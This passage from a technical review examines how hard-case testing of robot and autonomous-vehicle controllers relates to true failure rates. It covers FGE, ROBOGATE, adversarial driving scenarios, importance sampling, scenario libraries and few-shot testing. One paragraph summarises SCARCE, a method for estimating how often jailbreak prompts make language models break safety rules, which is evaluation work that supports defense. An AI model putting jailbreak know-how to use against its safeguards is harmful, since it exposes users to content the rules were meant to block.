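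Cao and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot on a single hard condition, moving at 1 m/s on snow. It held its heading and speed better, including in reverse on a wet road, than a network trained for ten times as many steps. But that network also lacked the built-in controller, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starts.

The method also needs many more starts as variables are added. With five settings per angle, the cart-pole needs 85 starts per pass, while a 12-variable drone would need about 5.2 million. Choosing the angles at random would cut that number but cover the angles less thoroughly. The ellipsoid is only an approximation. In the braking example, the true edge is the curve gap = v²/(2a), and an ellipse drawn inside it leaves out many survivable starts close to that curve.

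### Learning survivability from past runs

Many machines have no linear model that is accurate over the range that matters. For these, So and colleagues propose Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), which trains a policy while learning which starting conditions are survivable.

Its evidence comes from rollouts. A safe rollout proves that the starting state is survivable, but a failed one may only reflect a poor policy. So and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, because if random gusts affected the machine, even a safe run might be luck. They also cut rollouts off at 199 steps in a toy task and 1,000 steps in four others, so a "safe" label means safe for that long.

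This leaves FGE with reliable "yes" labels and no reliable "no" labels, while an ordinary classifier needs both. FGE therefore keeps a permanent list of every start that any earlier version of the policy survived, and trains its classifier on a mixture of that list and the latest rollouts. With a perfect fit, the classifier's score for a start would be

score(θ) = [α × k(θ) × d(θ) + (1 − α) × s(θ) × r(θ)] / [α × d(θ) + (1 − α) × r(θ)]

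Here d(θ) is how densely the list covers that start, r(θ) is how densely the latest rollouts cover it, and s(θ) is the current policy's success rate there. The term k(θ) is 1 for a survivable start and 0 otherwise, and α is the weight on the list.

Take a start on the list that the current policy survives only 30% of the time, and let the two densities be equal. Recent rollouts alone would give it a score of 0.30. With α = 0.5 the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and with α = 0.9 it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. (A shortened formula in the paper's main text gives 0.30 for α = 0.5, but the derivation in its appendix agrees with 0.65.)

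So and colleagues use α = 0.5 and treat a start as survivable if it scores at least 0.5. But if the latest rollouts cover the same start four times as densely as the list does, its score falls to 0.44, and the classifier wrongly marks it as unsurvivable.

A perfectly fitted classifier would give an impossible start a score of exactly zero, because such a start is never on the list and never produces a safe rollout. It would also give zero to a survivable start that no version of the policy has solved. Its scores don't distinguish these two kinds of start, so FGE has to keep trying both. A real network can still give an impossible start a high score if it resembles survivable ones.

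Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw the starts. FGE takes 88% from an explore distribution, made up of starts that the classifier marks as unsurvivable, and 10% from a rehearsal buffer of known survivable starts that gave the policy trouble. The other 2% come from the task's base distribution.
2. Run the policy from these starts, add any newly survived ones to the list, and update the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
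3. Retrain the classifier on the list and the latest rollouts.
4. Use a second network to predict the current policy's success on each listed start, and add the start with the lowest prediction to the rehearsal buffer.

In the toy task, exploring makes hard starts ten times more frequent once the policy has mastered the easy region. The base distribution puts 0.01% of starts in the hard region and 9.99% in the impossible one. The explore distribution then draws only from these two regions, so one draw in 1,000 is hard, compared with one in 10,000 before. The gain is no larger because all the other draws are impossible starts. When the policy first survives a hard start, that start is added to the list, and rehearsal can return to it far more often.

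### Results by task

So and colleagues compared FGE with several other ways of choosing training starts. Domain randomization draws starts evenly. VDS trains three networks to predict the policy's results and favors starts where their predictions disagree. RARL trains an adversary to pick starts where the policy does badly.

| Task | What makes some starts hard | Reported result for FGE |
|---|---|---|
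| Falling agent (toy task) | A sideways push in a narrow passage | Largest gain over domain randomization |
| Car on a two-lane ring | Tight gaps between two other cars, with overtaking needed only rarely | Largest gain; safe in an overtaking case where VDS crashed |
| One-legged hopper | A gap between two platforms | Largest gain; safe in the gap, where VDS was not |
| Running robot on a moving platform | Keeping its head within a band as the platform drops | Largest gain |
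| Aircraft following another | Holding position despite excess thrust | Largest gain |
| Lander using camera images, two varied parameters | Landing among obstacles with limited fuel | Highest safety rate of four methods |
| Lander using camera images, nine varied parameters | The same, with the platform and obstacles moved too | Highest safety rate of four methods |

A method's "gain" is the share of hard starts it makes safe, where a hard start is one that domain randomization never survived. So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of challenging starts than the best existing method. RARL had the second-highest gain in three of the first five tasks, but it also failed on the most starts that domain randomization had handled. An adversary that looks only for failure can therefore find hard cases and still make the policy worse on other starts.

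On the hopper task, the robot quickly learned to stay safe on flat ground, the classifier marked those starts as survivable, and FGE stopped exploring them. Eventually a third of its samples fell on the gap. On the car task, removing the explore distribution reduced coverage substantially. Removing rehearsal reduced coverage of hard starts less but made the policy lose more easy ones.

These experiments show that FGE finds useful starting points for training. Its list and rehearsal buffer could also serve as a test set, but not a held-out one for the policy that trained on them.

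### A score that depends on the competitors

The published safety rates cover only starts that at least one tested method survived, and the tested methods include every stripped-down version of FGE. Each score therefore depends on which other methods were tested.

Suppose a task has 1,000 equally likely survivable starts. Policy A survives 800 of them, so its true safety rate over survivable starts is 80%. All the tested policies together survive 850, and A's published score counts only those starts, so it is 800/850, or 94%. If a new policy is added that survives 50 other starts, A's score drops to 800/900, or 89%, although A has not changed.

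Adding a method multiplies every existing score by the same factor, here 850/900, so the existing methods keep their ranking. Comparisons within the paper are therefore sound on this point, but scores from different papers are not comparable because each paper has its own denominator.

The survivable starts that no method solved are a bigger problem, since leaving them out raises every score. All the methods in the paper train with PPO and differ mainly in how they choose starts, so they may well fail on the same ones. FGE's coverage was close to 100% on each of the first five tasks, but outside the toy task FGE also accounted for almost all the starts that only one method survived, so its own successes set much of the standard it was measured against. A score near 100% means FGE solved nearly every start that any tested method solved, but there could be few or many survivable starts that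 none of them solved.

The measure of gain has a similar weakness. It depends on which starts domain randomization failed in every training run, and the paper reports three runs per method. With more runs, domain randomization would probably solve a few more starts, and the "hard" group would shrink.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* has the same difficulty with a learned safe set. It draws about half of its test starts from inside the predicted safe set and half from outside, then runs the policy that the learned safety function prescribes. Failures from inside the set are clear errors, but failures from outside could mean either that the starts are unsurvivable or that this policy is poor. The paper therefore cautions that failures outside the set do not show that it is close to the largest possible.

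### Sampling where outcomes are mixed

Another approach looks for conditions in which a controller sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, without testing whether those conditions are survivable. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) tested this approach on simulated robot arms that pick up and place objects. The controller was scripted, not learned, and the outcome was task success, which required finishing on time as well as avoiding collisions.

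Kim began with 20,000 runs spread evenly over the test conditions, 10,000 on each of two robot arms. For one arm, the Franka Panda, Kim then divided the range of each continuous parameter, such as friction or object mass, into ten bins and kept those with success rates between 30% and 70%. Kim then did 10,000 more runs with all of these parameters inside their retained ranges, sampling heavy, slippery objects more often.

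The arm's success rate rose from 33.3% in the even sample to 63.9% in the focused one. Kim takes this as confirmation that the procedure found the transition zone, but the average alone cannot show that, because a sample of 64% trivial cases and 36% impossible ones would have the same average. The share of the focused sample that fell in the 30–70% zone is a more direct measure, and it was 31.1%. Kim calls this a moderate improvement, yet also says that even sampling within the narrowed ranges should give about 40%.

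Treating parameters one at a time may be part of the reason. A friction level with 50% success overall might combine light objects that the arm always lifts with heavy ones that it always drops. Kim's own fitted boundary depends on both parameters:

friction needed for 50% success = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

where m is the mass in kilograms. The formula gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although the paper's text states 0.62 for the latter. Separate ranges for friction and mass form a box, which cannot follow a sloping boundary.

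Kim also fitted a model that predicts failure from the test conditions. Its AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, rose from 0.754 to 0.780 when Kim added the focused runs. But these runs also doubled the data, and Kim did not compare them with 10,000 more evenly spread runs, so the improvement may come partly from the larger sample.

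Even where it works, this kind of sampling finds the limits of one controller. It discards conditions with a success rate below 30%, and some of those may be easy for a better controller.

A separate part of ROBOGATE shows that survivable cases can still be useless for comparing controllers. Kim tested seven learned models, which turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements, on a fixed suite of 68 scenarios. The scripted controller completed all 68, so every scenario was feasible, but none of the learned models completed any, so their success rates can't be used to rank them. They probably didn't fail because the cases were hard, since they also failed under ordinary conditions. One of them had scored 97.65% in the simulator used for its training data, and Kim attributes its failure on the suite to differences between the two simulators.

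### Traffic scenarios with a way out

A tester can make any driving planner crash by having another car swerve into it at the last moment. Recent generators of driving scenarios therefore check whether the car under test (the ego vehicle) could have avoided the collision. These checks vary considerably in strictness.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before the collision, the ego vehicle had 5 m of free space to the side or enough distance ahead to stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 m to spare. The paper calls the result "weak evidence", and the sideways rule is one reason it is weak. A car that can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² can move only 1 m in the last half second before impact, so 5 m of free space at that point would not help it much.

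*RiskStage* (2026) keeps a scenario only if the ego vehicle would crash on its recorded path and a search finds a drivable response that avoids the other traffic. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) looks for collisions with the current policy only among scenarios that leave it a feasible solution. *SaFeR* (2026) uses a learned value function to separate unavoidable collisions from those that some evasive policy could avoid, so its screening is only as accurate as that function. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) grades collisions as easy, medium or hard by how sharply a reference driver model would have to brake.

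*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed check of whether a case is survivable. The method starts from a traffic scene in which the ego vehicle's planned path is free of collisions. It makes the smallest change to another vehicle's path that would threaten the ego vehicle if it did not react, such as a close cut-in or hard braking ahead. It then fixes the other vehicle's path and searches for a way for the ego vehicle to escape. The ego vehicle must keep to its original path until 0.6 s after the threat becomes observable, so it cannot escape by reacting before a driver could have seen the threat.

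The order of these steps matters. When Zeng and colleagues let the software also move the attacking vehicle to satisfy the ego vehicle's safety requirements, it moved the attacker away, and the share of attempts that gave a valid scenario fell from 71% to 1%.

Separate programs, which share no code with the generator, judge the results. They check that:

- the threat is real, meaning that an unreacting ego vehicle would hit the braking car or, in a cut-in, be too close to it for safety even if it could brake at 8 m/s²
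- the threat has an identifiable onset
- the generated response avoids every collision, except when another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind
- the attacker stays on the road and clear of third parties.

For scenes from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios for testing planners, they also run a standard drivability checker. Of 400 attempts, 284 passed. This check would probably catch a coding error in the generator, but because the same team wrote the generator and the judges, it could miss a misunderstanding of what makes a scenario fair that is common to both.

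The software had computed each response using full knowledge of what the attacker would do next, which no real driver has. Zeng and colleagues therefore tried a response that needs no foresight, in which the car keeps going until the reaction delay is over and then brakes in lane. It avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios and never needed to brake harder than 2.0 m/s², which is fairly gentle. This is strong evidence that the default scenarios are survivable within the simulation, but it also means that they are not very hard.

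### How two learned planners fared

Zeng and colleagues then tested two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on 100 valid scenarios from CommonRoad and 100 from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. Each planner drove every scenario four times and also drove the unedited seeds. A run counted as a failure if the planner was at fault in a collision or left the drivable area.

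| Data | Planner | Failures on seeds | Failures on edited scenarios | Rise in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | 5 (2 to 10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | 15 (9 to 21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | 10 (3 to 18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | 15 (5 to 25) |

Rounding explains the apparent mismatches. Almost all the added failures were collisions with the attacking vehicle that braking would have avoided, so they count as the planners' fault. The edited nuScenes scenarios also separated the two planners more clearly than the seeds did, with failure rates of 6% and 17% instead of 0% and 2%. On CommonRoad the difference was smaller and the intervals overlapped widely.

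Zeng and colleagues dropped seeds in which the ego vehicle's planned path led to a collision or off the road, so the remaining seeds are not a sample of ordinary traffic. On CommonRoad, Diffusion Planner produced that path, which helps explain its low failure rate there. With seeds from a different planner, the rises on CommonRoad were 7 and 18 points. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a threat to an initially safe scene, not how much more dangerous the scenarios are than normal driving.

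Zeng and colleagues could also make the scenarios harder by raising the deceleration the ego vehicle would need to stop behind the attacker if it had not reacted by the end of the reaction delay. They required this deceleration to exceed 2, 3 or 4 m/s² in tests on 100 nuScenes cases in which the car ahead brakes. At the highest setting, the median braking needed to avoid a crash rose from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s², while the number of valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64. Fewer scenarios are avoidable as the required braking increases because the ego vehicle has a braking limit and a reaction delay.

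The planners' failure rates rose much more. The table compares the default and the 4 m/s² setting on the same cases.

| Cases | Diffusion Planner, default | Diffusion Planner, harder | Flow Planner, default | Flow Planner, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking ahead, nuScenes (64) | 8% | 11% | 13% | 42% |
| Braking ahead, CommonRoad (82) | 9% | 28% | 14% | 57% |
| Cut-in, nuScenes (62) | 2% | 15% | 9% | 58% |

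Flow Planner did worse than Diffusion Planner in every row at both severity settings, but the failure rates depended on the setting. Changing one constant in the test design raised Flow Planner's failure rate on the cut-ins from 9% to 58%. Neither figure reflects how often such cut-ins occur on the road.

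## Estimation studies: turning results on hard cases into a failure rate

Suppose hard cases make up 0.1% of a machine's use and the rest is routine. Policy A fails 20% of hard cases and 1 in 100,000 routine ones. Policy B fails 10% of hard cases and 3 in 10,000 routine ones. On a test set of only hard cases, B fails half as often as A, but in actual use it fails nearly twice as often.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
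|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the hard set | 20% | 10% |
| Failures in hard cases, per 10,000 runs in use | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Failures in routine cases, per 10,000 runs in use | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| All failures, per 10,000 runs in use | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Multiplying each score by the exposure of hard cases, 0.1%, gives an estimated failure rate of 2.0 per 10,000 runs for A, which is 5% too low, and 1.0 for B, which is 75% too low. B still looks better than A because most of its failures are in routine cases, which the set leaves out. Another 10,000 routine runs of each would probably expose the problem, since B would have a 95% chance of failing at least once and A would have a chance of about 10%.

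Leaving out a rare type of case can matter too. Suppose nobody listed a third type, which makes up 0.01% of use and which A fails half the time. It adds 0.5 failures per 10,000 runs, so A's true rate is about 2.6. The reweighted hard set still gives 2.0, which is 23% too low, and the error can't be detected from its results.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester draw hard cases often and still estimate the failure probability. The tester draws starts from a test distribution q(θ) that favors hard cases, then corrects for the difference from real use. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure probability by q(θ) gives the correction:

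P(π) = Σ p(θ) × F(π, θ) = Σ q(θ) × [p(θ)/q(θ)] × F(π, θ)

The right-hand side is an average over starts drawn from q, with each result multiplied by the weight p(θ)/q(θ). After n draws, the estimate is therefore

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [p(θᵢ)/q(θᵢ)] × F(π, θᵢ), summed over the n draws

If hard cases make up 1 in 1,000 cases in use but half of those drawn for the test, they are 500 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure in a hard case counts as 1/500 of a failure. Routine cases are about half as common in the test as in use, so each failure in a routine case counts as about 2.

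The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test, if every case that can contribute failures has some chance of being drawn. This means q(θ) must be above zero wherever p(θ) × F(π, θ) is. Because a tester doesn't know in advance where the failures are, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) requires q to be above zero for every scenario that occurs in real use.

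A truncated set breaks this condition because q is zero for every case outside it. As the tester adds runs, the estimate converges to the sum of p(θ) × F(π, θ) over the set alone. If the exposures are correct, leaving out the other cases can only make the estimate too low. The calculated margin of error reflects only the variation among cases inside the set, so adding runs narrows it without correcting this bias.

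Including the routine cases has a cost. To estimate a failure probability to within a fraction β of its value with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

n = (1.96/β)² × σ²/P²

runs, where σ² is the variance of a single weighted result. For policy A and β = 20%, sampling at natural frequencies takes about 457,000 runs. Drawing half of the runs from hard cases reduces this to 44,000. If A failed only in hard cases, 384 runs on those cases would be enough. The few routine failures account for only 5% of A's failure rate, but each carries 1,000 times the weight of a hard one, so they dominate the uncertainty. Importance sampling is therefore most useful when nearly all failures occur where the tester expects them.

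### Scenario libraries

Feng and colleagues use importance sampling to test automated vehicles with what they call a scenario library. They give each scenario x a criticality:

V(x) = (chance of failure in x) × (exposure of x)

The second factor comes from recordings of ordinary driving. The first is not known beforehand, because the test is meant to find the vehicle's failures. To estimate it, Feng and colleagues replace the vehicle with a surrogate model, a simulated driver that shares the general habits of competent drivers, such as keeping a safe distance. They fit the model to human driving because little data from automated vehicles was public.

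Searching for high criticality directly doesn't work well. The surrogate never crashes in most scenarios, so criticality is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Feng and colleagues build the library in three steps:

1. Define a smoother score that still varies among safe scenarios. For a cut-in, they add the shortest time to collision during the run to the scenario's distance from commonly observed ones, so a low score means both dangerous and fairly common.
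2. Minimize this score from many different starting points. This finds separate pockets of critical scenarios.
3. Spread outward from each pocket, like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program, and keep every connected scenario whose criticality exceeds a threshold.

With the usual setting, the threshold admits scenarios that account for more than an average share of the surrogate's failures.

The tester then draws a scenario from the library with probability 1 − ε, in proportion to criticality, or from outside the library with probability ε, where all scenarios are equally likely. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of rule ε-greedy. Because every scenario could be selected, Feng and colleagues could prove that the weighted estimate is unbiased. Without the outside draws, the estimate is unbiased only if the vehicle never fails outside the library.

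They also proved that the variance can be zero. Suppose that all failures lie in the library, that all draws come from it, and that the vehicle's chance of failure in each scenario is a constant k times the surrogate's. If W is the total criticality of the library, each draw contributes

exposure × k × (surrogate's chance of failure) ÷ [V(x)/W] = k × W

This is the same for every scenario and equals the failure probability, so one test would be enough. But if each scenario always ends either in a crash or safely, k has to be 1, and the surrogate must crash in exactly the same scenarios as the vehicle. The tester could then get the failure probability from the surrogate alone. Feng and colleagues accept that these conditions never hold exactly. They take the result to show that the variance comes from differences between the surrogate and the vehicle.

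Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, tried the method on three tasks. They compared it with sampling simulated scenarios at their natural frequency. They stopped each test when the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimate for the cut-in task and 20% for the other two tasks.

| Task | Possible scenarios | Tests with the library | Tests at natural frequency | Ratio |
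|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in (crash) | 3,420 | 51 | 96,300 | 1,888 |
| Leaving a highway (missed exit) | 1.64 million | 2,600 | 660,000 | 255 |
| Following a car for 30 seconds (crash) | about 10^49 | 50 | 18.75 million | 375,000 |

For cut-ins, the exposures came from 414,770 events recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the library held 184 scenarios. The highway library held 1,895.

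The car-following scenarios are too numerous for any computer to list, because the lead car can change its acceleration every second. Feng and colleagues stored a value for each of about 1.4 million combinations of situation and action. Each value is the chance that the surrogate eventually crashes after that action, multiplied by how often drivers take the action in that situation. They computed these values with reinforcement learning, working backwards from the crashes. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards in much the same way, but it assumes a worst-case opponent where they used probabilities. The computation took about 20 minutes on one workstation.

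Feng and colleagues attribute the wide range of ratios mainly to how well each surrogate matched the vehicle, but the rarity of failures also matters. The cut-in and car-following libraries needed almost the same number of tests, 51 and 50, yet their ratios differ by a factor of 200. Most of that difference arises because natural sampling needs more runs when crashes are rarer. A very large ratio may therefore mean only that natural sampling was impractical.

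The vehicles under test were also simulated and followed fairly simple rules. In two of the three tasks, the vehicle was a model that combined adaptive cruise control with emergency braking, and the surrogate was the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow the car ahead. These two models have much more in common with each other than a neural network might have with either.

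### The objection to worst cases

Feng and colleagues argue that most earlier methods overvalue worst-case scenarios. Their extreme example is a meteor hitting a car, which is very dangerous but too rare to be a basis for judging the car's performance. The formula for the failure probability supports their argument, because a scenario with an exposure of one in a billion can add at most one in a billion to the total.

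In one situation in the car-following test, the lead car is travelling at 38 m/s, and the car behind is 6 m away and closing at 2 m/s. The worst the lead car can do is brake at its limit of 4 m/s². The test most often uses 3.4 m/s² instead, because braking that hard is more common among drivers and still dangerous.

They also object that a developer can train a vehicle to do well on a fixed list of tests, and that searches for one vehicle's worst cases produce scenarios that suit only that vehicle.

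The argument about exposure rules out using a worst-case set to estimate a failure rate, but it is a weaker objection to using the set to find faults, because any crash in a survivable scenario reveals a fault.

### When the surrogate and the policy differ

The braking example shows how a mismatch affects the estimate. Suppose the surrogate is the driver who brakes promptly and the vehicle under test uses the late policy. On ice, the surrogate crashes from gaps below 56.3 m, so the library holds exactly those starts. It contains none of the starts from 56.3 m to 63.8 m, where the late policy is at fault. Sampling only from the library would give a failure probability of 3.75 in 10,000 instead of 4.82. That estimate is 22% too low because it omits the crashes that are the policy's fault.

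Draws from outside the library are supposed to prevent this. Feng and colleagues recommend setting ε to the share of the surrogate's failures that fall outside the library. In this example that share is zero, so following the rule would remove the outside draws and bias the estimate. The rule doesn't account for failures that don't occur in the surrogate.

Suppose the tester uses ε = 5% anyway and spreads those draws evenly over all dry and icy starts outside the library. About one draw in 300 hits the band where the late policy is at fault, and a failure there carries 82 times the weight of a library failure. A test of 51 runs misses the band 84% of the time. When it does, the tester would typically calculate a margin of error of about 6% around an estimate that is 22% too low. If one run hits the band, the estimate jumps to about 10 in 10,000, twice the true value. The average over many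 such tests is correct, but a tester normally runs only one. Getting within 20% takes about 1,400 runs, still far fewer than the 199,000 needed at natural frequencies.

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, measured how many more tests a poor surrogate requires and proposed a remedy. They reused the cut-in task and the same kind of simulated vehicle but deliberately chose a surrogate that matched the vehicle less well. The fixed library needed 2,090 tests to reach a 20% margin of error. The earlier study needed 51 tests for a 30% margin, equivalent to about 115 tests at 20%, so the worse surrogate required roughly 18 times as many tests.

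Feng and colleagues address this by correcting the surrogate during the test. Many of the first 50 runs use scenarios from outside the library, to find where the vehicle and the surrogate differ. A statistical model then estimates the difference across all 3,420 scenarios, and the next 50 runs test the scenarios where correcting it should reduce the variance most. With the corrected library, 21 more runs were enough, for a total of 121, compared with 190,000 when scenarios were sampled at their natural frequencies. Over 100 repetitions the average was again 121, and every repetition needed fewer tests than the fixed library. The scenarios had only two variables, but they leave open how to do this with many.

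Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, adapt the test at every step of a run and apply it to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They treat the environment as an opponent and gradually make it favor the events that lead to failure. If the environment makes several random choices u during a run, each in some state s, the weight of the run is the product of the weights of its choices:

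weight = [p(u₁|s₁)/q(u₁|s₁)] × [p(u₂|s₂)/q(u₂|s₂)] × …

Their simplest test is a small grid on which the policy has to reach a goal without getting stuck or entering a moving patch of lava. The policy fails about 4 times in 1,000. Ordinary sampling took 19,306 episodes on average to reach a stable estimate of that rate, while the adaptive method took 552 and gave nearly the same answer. The adaptive method's episodes were longer, so it reduced the number of episodes 35-fold but the number of simulated steps only about ninefold. Xu and colleagues prove convergence for small problems like this one, where a table can hold a value for every state.

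### Dense reinforcement learning and staged sampling

The product of weights is hard to control in traffic. If a test doubles the probability of every choice in a 30-step run relative to real traffic, the run's weight is 0.5^30, or about one in a billion, but if it doubles the probability of only three choices, the weight is 0.125. The other cars should therefore behave naturally except at the few moments when unnatural behaviour could cause a crash.

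Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, train surrounding cars to do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles because very few steps in recorded traffic have any bearing on a crash. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uncritical steps from the training data and joins the critical ones together. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the university's own news service, training only on safety-critical data lets test vehicles meet more rare events in less time. The paper, published in *Nature*, reports that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as natural sampling and remained unbiased. It also includes test-track runs in which a real car drove among simulated ones.

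"Unbiased" here means that the accelerated test gives, on average, the crash rate that a very long run in the same simulated traffic would give. If the traffic model never produces some kind of event, such as the unlisted type of case in the opening example, that event has zero probability in both the accelerated and the ordinary simulation, and the weights cannot correct for its absence.

Later work addresses the mismatch with the vehicle and the number of tests. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines dense reinforcement learning with an adaptive test environment. Shuo Feng, lead author of the *Nature* paper, also worked on few-shot testing, a method for testers who can do only a handful of runs.

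*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to fixed test sets for language models. A fixed list of jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules, gives a success rate for those attacks but not the chance of a violation among real users, most of whom are harmless. Wang and colleagues estimate this chance by sampling in stages. Each stage keeps the roughly one-tenth of samples from the previous stage that are closest to a violation, and the shares are then multiplied. Five stages can estimate a probability of one in 100,000 with about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for direct sampling. To score closeness to a violation, they use the internal activity of a second model that judges whether answers are safe. Their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but those values were themselves uncertain by about 28%,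 so the true error could be much larger. The method also needs a correction factor fitted to labelled attacks. A factor fitted to one style of attack gave an error of about 42% on another style, which refitting reduced to 2.9%. The tester must also assume what proportion of users are attackers, and any error in that assumption carries over to the final rate.

### Few-shot testing

A regulator testing a real car on a track may be able to run only 5, 10 or 20 cases, which is too few for random draws to be reliable, even with good weights. In *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore search for one fixed set of cases instead.

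Each test case stands for all the scenarios that are closer to it than to any other test case, and its weight is their total exposure:

estimate = Σ wᵢ × F(π, xᵢ), where wᵢ = Σ p(x) over all x nearest to xᵢ

If the car crashes in case xᵢ, the estimate assumes that it would crash in that whole neighbourhood. To choose the cases, Li and colleagues take a family M of surrogate drivers whose true failure rates they can compute, and look for the set whose largest error over the family is smallest:

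minimize, over sets of n cases, the maximum over m in M of |estimate for m − true rate of m|

Li and colleagues' family of drivers contains four versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, from cautious to aggressive, and every weighted average of the four. An equal average of two drivers has a 50% chance of crashing wherever exactly one of them crashes. Averaging drivers also averages their errors, so the largest error always occurs at one of the four original drivers, and the computer has to check only those four errors for each candidate set. They also add a penalty when scenarios near a test case have different outcomes from it.

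In the braking example, three cases are enough to give the exact failure rate on icy starts for a family made up of the prompt driver and the late policy. The cases have gaps of 52.5 m, 60 m and 67.5 m. Their neighbourhoods meet halfway between them, at 56.3 m and 63.8 m, which are exactly the two drivers' crash limits. The prompt driver crashes only in the first case, and the weights give it a failure rate of 37.5% on ice. The late policy crashes in the first two, which gives 48.2%.

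Li and colleagues tested cut-ins with a simulated car that followed another version of the Intelligent Driver Model. They ran each method 100 times, starting the few-shot search from a different random set each time. The table gives the average error in crashes per 1,000 cut-ins.

| Method | 5 cases | 10 cases | 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases drawn at natural frequency | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Cases spread evenly | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
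| Few-shot set | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The paper gives the car's crash rate as 0.3 per 1,000, which would make the few-shot errors about three to four times that rate. The 0.3 is probably a misprint for 3, since a follow-up paper reports almost the same errors for a car with a rate of 2.97 per 1,000. If so, the few-shot errors are roughly 30% to 40% of the true rate.

*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) follows up on this work by replacing distance with a learned measure of similarity. A neural network scores how informative each test case is about every other scenario. Li and colleagues compared the new method with the earlier one on three simulated cars, repeating each test 1,000 times. The table gives average errors as a percentage of the true rate.

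| Car's crash rate per 1,000 cut-ins | Distance: 5 / 10 / 20 cases | Learned similarity: 5 / 10 / 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 38 / 36 / 28% | 24 / 20 / 13% |
| 1.42 | 54 / 40 / 33% | 42 / 27 / 14% |
| 0.66 | 100 / 75 / 50% | 35 / 31 / 23% |

These are good results for so few tests, since 10 evenly spread cases gave an average error of 97% to 116%. But with 10 or 20 cases, both few-shot methods had their largest relative error for the safest car, and even that car crashed in about 1 in 1,500 cut-ins. A regulator would also use only one set of cases, while the reported errors are averages over 1,000 sets. In the worst 1% of repetitions with 10 cases, the learned method's error for the safest car was at least 60%.

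### Policies outside the family

Few-shot testing relies on the real policy resembling the surrogate family. Li and colleagues' results provide a test of this assumption. For a 10-case set optimized only for the family, they calculated a maximum error of 1.49 crashes per 10,000 cut-ins. They then drew 1,000 drivers from the family, and the error for every driver was below that maximum.

The three cars in the table are not exactly in the family. With 10 cases and the same settings, their average errors were 5.6, 3.9 and 2.1 per 10,000, all above the limit that holds for every member of the family. These cars differ from the surrogates only in the parameter values of their shared driving formula, whereas a neural network could differ from the family much more.

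The icy-road example shows why small differences matter. Suppose a policy brakes 0.3 s late, so it crashes when the gap is below 60.8 m. This policy lies between the two surrogates, but averaging them would not reproduce its sharp limit. Because it crashes in the 60 m case, the three-case set estimates its failure rate on ice at 48.2%, while the true rate is 43.9%.

An irregular policy can cause a much larger error. If a network generally brakes promptly but also fails from gaps between 80 m and 90 m, its results on all three cases are the same as the prompt driver's. The estimated failure rate is 37.5%, but the true rate is 51.8%. Repeating the test would not reveal the difference, because the cases are fixed.

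Li and colleagues extend their error limit to policies outside the family by adding two terms for the difference between the real policy and the surrogates. The first is the effect of that difference on the estimate, and the second is its effect on the true failure rate. A better choice of cases can reduce only the first. Calculating either term requires knowing how the real policy differs from the surrogates.

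The few-shot sets would be especially likely to underestimate the failure rate of Policy B from the opening example. They place most of their cases near the surrogates' crash limits, where the surrogates disagree, and only a few in common, safe conditions. Those few have large weights because they represent most driving. B fails 3 in 10,000 routine cases, so if a set had three of them, B would pass all three 99.9% of the time. The test would then miss all of B's routine failures, which are three quarters of its total failures, and B would again tend to look safer than A.

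## Comparisons with complete or verified results

The error of a partial test is normally unknown because the omitted cases have no results. In a few studies, researchers obtained those results by running every case on a grid, proving a property for every state in a model, or choosing a problem small enough for a numerical solver. These studies show how far the partial test was from the full answer and whether it overstated or understated safety.

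### A stunt turn on a full grid

In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, steers hard until it has spun 180°, and drives off forwards in the same direction of travel. Such a fast rotation can sometimes take a car clear of an obstacle that it would hit if it only braked.

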